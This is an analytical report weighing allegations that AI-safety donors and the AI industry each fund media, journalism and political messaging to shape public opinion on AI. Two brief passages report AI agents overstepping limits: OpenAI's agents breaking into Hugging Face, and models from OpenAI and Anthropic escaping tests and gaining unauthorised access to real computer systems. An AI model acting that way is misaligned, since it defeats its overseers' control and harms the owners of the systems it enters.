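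Donors can still decide who gets heard without changing anyone's beliefs, so the speakers' sincerity does not settle whether the funding is an influence campaign. According to the Post's article in The Philadelphia Inquirer, most AI experts in universities and industry say there is no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to the whole species. If donors mainly pay the more worried people to make videos, viewers may come to think that most experts are that worried, even if everyone in the videos is honest.

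Donors' preferences also affect who can do this work full-time. Good Ventures, for instance, has told Coefficient that it is not the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre advocacy on AI policy. Coefficient says it sends such projects to other donors, and that the shortage is of good projects rather than money.

Funding for journalism on one subject can also help publicise views on another. In June 2025 Open Philanthropy gave $1 million to The Argument, a centre-left publication, for journalism about abundance, progress and economic growth. The Washington Examiner noted that The Argument later published a favourable review of a book that says AI companies risk destroying humanity. The grant was not for that review, and the writer may well have praised the book anyway, but Open Philanthropy had helped pay for the publication that ran it.

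### What the industry spends

The claim that the industry spends more on persuasion is easiest to defend for elections. Andreessen's firm helped launch a super PAC called Leading the Future in August 2025, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was another founding backer. A super PAC can spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future started with more than $100 million, about three times what Tarbell, Kurzgesagt and Rational Animations together had received since 2021. Meta has also put money into super PACs, and David Sacks started one of his own after leaving the White House.

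Money given to newsrooms is a fairer comparison, because campaign advertising is not journalism and the AI safety side has political committees too. Tofel, who used to run the business side of the investigative newsroom ProPublica, calculated in October 2026 that OpenAI had given American newsrooms $25 million in cash over the previous few years. Tarbell received nearly the same amount, $26 million, from all its donors between 2022 and 2026. OpenAI's full total is considerably larger, because Tofel left out several big one-off gifts.

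Some of OpenAI's money goes through the Lenfest Institute for Journalism, which runs a fellowship programme for local news. *OpenAI adds another $10 million to Lenfest AI fellowships* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reported that half of the latest contribution is cash and half is credit for using OpenAI's products. Microsoft matched OpenAI's first contribution in 2024 but has not joined this round.

The fellows do a different job from Tarbell's. OpenAI Academy's *Building and Scaling AI in News Organizations* describes them as 11 AI engineers who work inside news organisations. The one at The Philadelphia Inquirer built a chatbot for searching the paper's archives. An engineer who builds a search tool has much less influence over what a newspaper publishes about AI than a reporter who covers it, so Tarbell's money can affect the news more directly, even though the two sums are similar.

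OpenAI could still gain indirectly. Tofel, who says he sometimes consults for Lenfest, thinks the company almost certainly sees the money as marketing that might also soften demands for regulation. He trusts editors to stay independent, but thinks this gets harder as the gifts get larger. Werdmuller (2026), who hired two of the fellows when he was a technology director at ProPublica, writes in *The Lenfest AI Collaborative has additional funding* that he never felt he had to be less cautious about AI. People at Tarbell's host newsrooms say much the same about their fellows. Disliking the donor is not enough reason to believe one group and dismiss the other.

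Tofel is less worried about rich individuals who made their money in AI than about AI companies, partly because he expects there to be many such donors with different motives. That may be true of the new money from Anthropic, but Tarbell depends on a single funder, Coefficient, for most of its money.

The industry's media spending goes beyond Lenfest. In October 2026 the OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) announced $50 million for 163 nonprofits, with local journalism as one of three priorities. OpenAI has also bought TBPN, an online talk show about technology. The Decoder called the purchase an attempt to steer public opinion about AI, but also suggested it might just be a favour, since OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman had funded one host's first company in 2013.

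A reporter for The Wire by Acutus, a pro-AI news site, asked Calvin for an interview but appears not to exist. AIChief's *Is OpenAI's PAC funding an AI-staffed 'news' site?*, a short summary of a report in The Verge, suggests that many of the site's other reporters are bots and that a pro-AI super PAC may be paying for it. Such funding would be a clearer case of concealment than anything the critics have found at Tarbell, but the link is unproven.

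Both sides have hired political professionals. Tani reported that OpenAI had recruited senior Democrats to lobby in California and Republicans to lobby in Washington, and that Open Philanthropy had added political communications staff before it changed its name. The largest sums still seem to go to elections. Tofel estimated that OpenAI spent about as much trying to influence one Manhattan congressional primary in spring 2026 as it had given newsrooms through Lenfest over several years.

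The industry spends more than AI-risk funders on elections, and the two spend roughly the same on journalism if we leave out OpenAI's one-off gifts. AI-risk funders would appear to spend more if a critic used Weiss-Blatt's total for all AI-risk grants, but that would compare laboratory work with campaign advertisements.

The comparison does not answer the complaint about disclosure, because NBC's readers should have known about FLI's gift to Tarbell however much Leading the Future was spending. It does mean that Sacks's motives can be questioned too, as Andreessen's can. Merve Hickok, who runs a nonprofit that campaigns for fairness and accountability in AI, told the Post that the money behind the two camps had polarised the field. She said policymakers now either embrace AI safety or push back against it, when they need to give more attention to the technology's effects on civil rights.

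## What the evidence shows on the disputed points

### Funding and coverage

The academic study that bears most directly on the question, *Foundation Funding and the Boundaries of Journalism* (2019), found that donors change journalism mainly by changing which stories get done. Martin Scott, Mel Bunce and Kate Wright drew on 74 interviews with the foundations most active in funding non-profit international news and with the journalists they supported. The foundations generally did not try to dictate content, but their funding led journalists to take on new tasks outside editing and reporting. It also gave them reasons to write longer stories, outside the day's main news, that covered themes their funders cared about and aimed to make an impact.

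An editorial firewall would prevent none of this, because it can happen without a donor ever seeing an article.

The study is a limited guide to Tarbell. It relied on interviews, which show only what people notice and are willing to admit, and a journalist who has absorbed a funder's priorities may not notice the influence. The outlets were also non-profits, some of which could hardly survive without grants. NBC and Bloomberg could keep operating without a Tarbell fellow, so they are probably under less pressure to please the funder.

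Nobody appears to have published a systematic analysis of stories by Tarbell fellows, and the Washington Examiner gave only examples. For a proper test, researchers would collect all the AI stories from the host newsrooms, hide the bylines, and have readers record how often each story mentions extinction and whom it quotes. They would then compare the fellows' stories with their colleagues', and could also compare each newsroom's coverage before and after its fellow arrived. The articles are public, so this would cost very little compared with the fellowships.

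A test like that would also help with claims about whom reporters quote. In September 2026 Brian Chau, who has led Alliance for the Future, a group opposed to AI regulation, claimed that the same donors had paid all six participants in a Guardian article on AI. The Guardian has hosted Tarbell fellows, according to The Dossier, so a reporter's salary could be one such link in some of its articles. But supporting Chau's claim would require evidence of a payment to each of the six, including its date and purpose. A donor's grant to someone's former employer is very different from a fee for appearing in an article. It also matters which links the article disclosed.

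Without those details, Chau's claim is only an allegation. Even with them, it would not show that donors had chosen the participants or told them what to say. Coefficient has funded hundreds of people who work on AI, so a reporter who called six experts on AI safety could easily reach six people with some connection to its money. Readers would still want to know about the shared funding, because it makes the six experts less independent of one another than they appear.

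### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage when a model learns from enormous amounts of text. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives" in a race to build superintelligence that could improve itself.

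The post had over 115 million views by the next day (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026) and 173 million by late September (Johnston, *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, 2026). Earlier warnings drew far fewer views. Jan Leike's similar post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million (Lichtenberg, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, 2026). Mrinank Sharma's post on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew about 1 million in two days.

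Some critics took the speed of the response as a sign of planning. In *The Birth of a Panic*, a column for the conservative site PJ Media, Thorne (2026) asked how an unknown researcher could have set off such a response and suggested that someone had orchestrated it. Thorne grouped the episode with other supposedly manufactured panics, including climate change and COVID, a standard so loose that almost any widespread alarm would count as planned.

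The speed with which a message spreads is weak evidence that someone planned it. Lichtenberg pointed to research by Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein on "availability cascades", in which people find a claim more plausible the more often they hear it, and so repeat it more. A cascade can happen without an organiser, and can spread a true warning as easily as a false one. If a donor network could produce 100 million views on demand, it is also hard to see why it let Leike and Sharma reach so few people.

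The critics have better evidence about Coxon's past. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, Goertzel (2026) reported that Coxon was a fellow in 2021 at Newspeak House, a London "college of political technology" that had reportedly taken money from two effective altruist funds. In 2022 Coxon received a $20,159 scholarship from Good Ventures, according to the Capital Research Center's reading of the foundation's filings. Goertzel, an AI researcher who wants to build human-level AI, admitted that the exact figure was "online gossip" because records of individual recipients no longer seemed to be public.

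If these ties are real, the popular story of a programmer alarmed by what he saw at work needs correcting. Coxon probably took the danger seriously before he joined either company, so his alarm is weaker evidence about what happens inside them than a sceptic's would be. But a scholarship of about $20,000 is a poor explanation for a resignation four years later. Coxon told Axios that he left two months before any of his Anthropic equity vested, which would have been around the time of the company's record listing. If his account is right, he gave up far more than the scholarship was worth.

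Some of Coxon's colleagues backed him while still working at Anthropic. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10% and said the company had no concrete plan for controlling superintelligence. Joe Benton, a safety researcher there, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". They aren't fully independent witnesses, since safety researchers choose that work partly because they are worried, but they know the company from the inside and had little to gain by embarrassing it.

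Goertzel's larger claim was that Coxon had joined the companies to change them from within and then timed his exit for effect, with help from an organised network. He noted that 80,000 Hours, a careers group funded by Open Philanthropy, had long advised people who wanted to do good to take jobs at AI companies. Coxon told TIME that, after leaving, he hoped to explain to the public what the next few years of AI might bring, but neither this nor the careers advice shows that anyone planned his resignation.

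The most specific evidence of planning concerns public relations. Pirate Wires, a technology publication founded by Mike Solana of the venture capital firm Founders Fund, reported on September 24 that a PR firm called DEY. was booking Coxon's interviews. DEY. represents many prominent people in AI safety. *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar after going public* (SmokingJoe, 2026), a forum post, reproduces the publication's summary, which said Coxon had insisted he was not working with any outside organisation. One anonymous source said DEY. had also booked interviews in advance, overlapping with Coxon's announcement, for Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

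Someone whose post has just reached 100 million people might well hire help to handle the calls, so the bookings alone prove little. The report about Soares would matter more if true, because it suggests that DEY. knew the date beforehand. But it rests on a single unnamed person, and Soares gives many interviews anyway. If Coxon had outside help and denied it, he misled the public. Critics who call this an influence campaign would still need to establish who paid DEY. and when it started work.

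Someone can plan a resignation for maximum publicity and still mean the warning. Campaigners, authors and whistleblowers all plan for publicity. Goertzel himself wrote that Coxon's fear "seems heartfelt". In *Some of All Fears*, Sharp (2026) called the warnings that month "ridiculous and irresponsible" but allowed that the people giving them might be sincere. Sharp attributed the warnings to AI researchers being zealots who live in an echo chamber. If that is right, they would give the same warnings with or without a publicist.

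The Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper, made the broadest charge. In *INVESTIGATION*, Wang (2026) described a "premeditated effort" by effective altruists to win public support for slowing AI, using Coxon's resignation and two events in July. OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A week later, more than 1,100 employees of the leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support ways of deliberately pacing AI development.

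Wang traced the letter's supporters to effective altruist money and institutions. The letter disclosed that there was coordination, crediting two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode, with organisational support. Page Hedley, one of Guidelight's leaders, spoke at an effective altruism conference in 2016 and later worked as a director at Longview Philanthropy. Encode lists the Survival and Flourishing Fund among its supporters.

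Some of the other links are very weak. Wang noted that Longview had received $17.9 million from Sam Bankman-Fried's Future Fund, but that fund collapsed in 2022 and Hedley joined Longview in 2024. Guidelight's other leader, Steven Adler, once worked at the Roots of Progress Institute, which promotes technological progress and is an unlikely background for someone who opposes it. Wang also noted that two members of Congress who had taken donations from Anthropic introduced AI bills two days after OpenAI's disclosure. But one was an amended version of an existing bill, and the other responded to news that OpenAI itself had released.

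Wang wrote that effective altruists "were able to instrumentalize" these events. Advocates of every kind use events they did not arrange, as gun control groups do after a shooting. To show premeditation, critics would need messages or plans from before September 8 that mention Coxon's resignation. The Future of Life Institute's grant for "messaging cohesion" is firmer evidence of coordination than anything the critics have published about Coxon.

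### The backlash

Coxon's critics also had organised help. Tyler Johnston, founder of the AI watchdog The Midas Project, studied the reaction for the newsletter Model Republic. Using AI tools and keyword searches, he collected over 10,000 posts from X and identified dozens of accounts that had attacked AI safety advocates. He sorted the posts into nine lines of attack, such as calling effective altruism a "doomer cult" or tying AI safety to the "woke left". All nine became much more common right after Coxon resigned.

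Johnston attributed much of the activity to an overlapping network of accounts linked to the AI industry or the White House. The network included the political groups Leading the Future and Innovation Council Action, Alliance for the Future, Andreessen Horowitz, and the *All-In* podcast, which has ties to Innovation Council Action. The White House shared the Pentagon's slogan against effective altruism, and President Trump called fears of AI taking over the world "a HOAX".

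These findings are good evidence that industry-linked accounts amplified the attacks, but weaker evidence that the industry organised them. Johnston searched for accounts that promoted the attacks, so his sample cannot show what share of all criticism came from the industry. A sudden rise in posts is also normal after big news. He also found heavy posting by people with no known industry ties, including some on the left who dismiss safety fears as hype. Having the same industry donor does not prove that recipients followed a shared script, and the same is true of Coefficient's grants.

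The evidence of concealment is stronger for Nathan Leamer's group, Build American AI. Obsolete reported that Johnston and the journalist Taylor Lorenz had linked the group to two anonymous accounts on X. One was called "Doomers are dumb". The other, "John Doomer", posed as an opponent of AI and posted violent rhetoric. If the link is right, the group secretly ran a caricature of its opponents, which is much worse than failing to mention a publicist.

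Separately, someone reportedly used an online platform to smear the industry's critics on behalf of Leading the Future. The group said an outside vendor had done this without its knowledge and that it had dropped the vendor.

### Where public worry comes from

A poll comparing Chinese and American views of AI gives little support to David Sacks, who cited it as proof that donors had manufactured distrust. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* gives the same percentages, which come from Ipsos surveys. In those surveys, 36% of the Dutch were positive about AI, compared with 39% of Americans, and Canadians were about as positive as Americans. The American figure had also risen four points since 2022, while the donors were spending.

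The Pew Research Center asks a different question, whether people feel more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. The share of Americans who were more concerned rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023. The Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction came out in between, so donors' money may have contributed. ChatGPT may have contributed too, since millions of people were trying it for the first time, and the timing can't separate the two effects. The share was still 50% in mid-2025, according to Pew's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025), although Tarbell had more than doubled its class of fellows since the year before. People who rated the risks to society as high most often said that AI would weaken human skills and connections.

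Experiments can isolate the effect of the message better than polls can. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in total in the United States and Britain. They showed participants news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate harms or emphasised its benefits. The headlines about catastrophic risk made people more worried about it but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias. In every case, participants were much more concerned about the immediate harms.

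Sacks is right that coverage of extinction can increase fear of extinction. But the experiments measured people's answers soon after they read a few headlines, so they don't show how long the effect lasts or how much of today's worry came from donor-funded media. The results also weaken the argument that talk of extinction distracts the public from present harms. Such talk could still distract lawmakers, whose time is limited.

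Coxon's post may have had a similar effect outside the laboratory. Johnston reported that Blue Rose Research, a polling firm, found that AI's importance to the public grew more in about a week than it had in the previous year. A warning about superintelligence can evidently get people's attention without necessarily persuading them.

The strongest opposition is to data centres, and it began well before that post. According to Lichtenberg, Heatmap, Echelon Insights and Gallup each found that opinion shifted in February and March 2026 from a roughly even three-way split to majority opposition. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that September, 64% of respondents opposed building data centres rapidly, and 77% were worried about electricity prices. In two other polls, at least 71% opposed having a data centre built nearby, more than opposed a nuclear plant.

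People acted on these views by opposing data centres. Data Center Watch counted at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, that local opposition had blocked or delayed in the first quarter of 2026. On November 3, 2026, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures to restrict data centres and sided against the industry in nearly all of them, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Opponents cited utility bills, water use and air pollution, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026). People can object to data centres on all of these grounds without believing that AI could end humanity.

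Some of the complaints may be exaggerated. Weiss-Blatt pointed out that data centres account for about 0.1% of the water used in Maricopa County, Arizona. She also noted that the journalist Karen Hao had to correct a water figure in a book because it was off by a factor of 4,500. But Hao writes about the industry's present harms, and a mistake about water is not evidence that donors worried about extinction paid to spread the fear.

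Critics have tried to find other sponsors for the opposition to data centres. In *The Data Center Fear Factory and the Money That Quietly Runs It*, the newsletter amuse on X pointed to Neville Roy Singham, an American businessman in Shanghai whose money has supported pro-China messaging. The newsletter admitted that this part of its case rested on "motive plus mechanism" rather than confessions.

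Advocacy groups sometimes help turn local anger into protests. Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI* is about Humans First, a group that mobilises the right against AI. Renee Spaziani helped organise a protest against a data centre in New Jersey after twice seeing an advertisement on Facebook. She had only just learned that one of the people behind the group had helped organise the rally on January 6, 2021. Her case supports the critics' complaint about disclosure, since she joined a campaign without knowing who ran it. It does not show that the campaign gave her the idea to oppose a data centre near her home.

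The AI companies have also released frightening news themselves. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic announced, about a week apart in the summer of 2026, that their models had escaped from tests and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Both companies paused some evaluations. Donor-funded groups could publicise this news without inventing it.

Even the fear that AI could cause human extinction does not depend on being paid. Weiss-Blatt herself places the protest group Stop AI outside the donor network. One of its two main organisers, Guido Reichstadter, had worked as a jeweller for 20 years and had protested over climate change and abortion rights before he spent 30 days on hunger strike outside Anthropic's office. The other, Sam Kirchner, had delivered food for DoorDash and lived in a homeless shelter for four months. When someone online asked about the group's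 finances, the group replied that it was poor.

In November 2025 Stop AI expelled Kirchner, who had renounced nonviolence and assaulted another member for refusing him access to the group's funds. OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over fears that he would attack its staff. Weiss-Blatt blamed the movement's apocalyptic language for radicalising him. People can pick up an idea from a funded organisation without receiving its money, so Stop AI's case does not show that donors had no part in spreading fear of AI.
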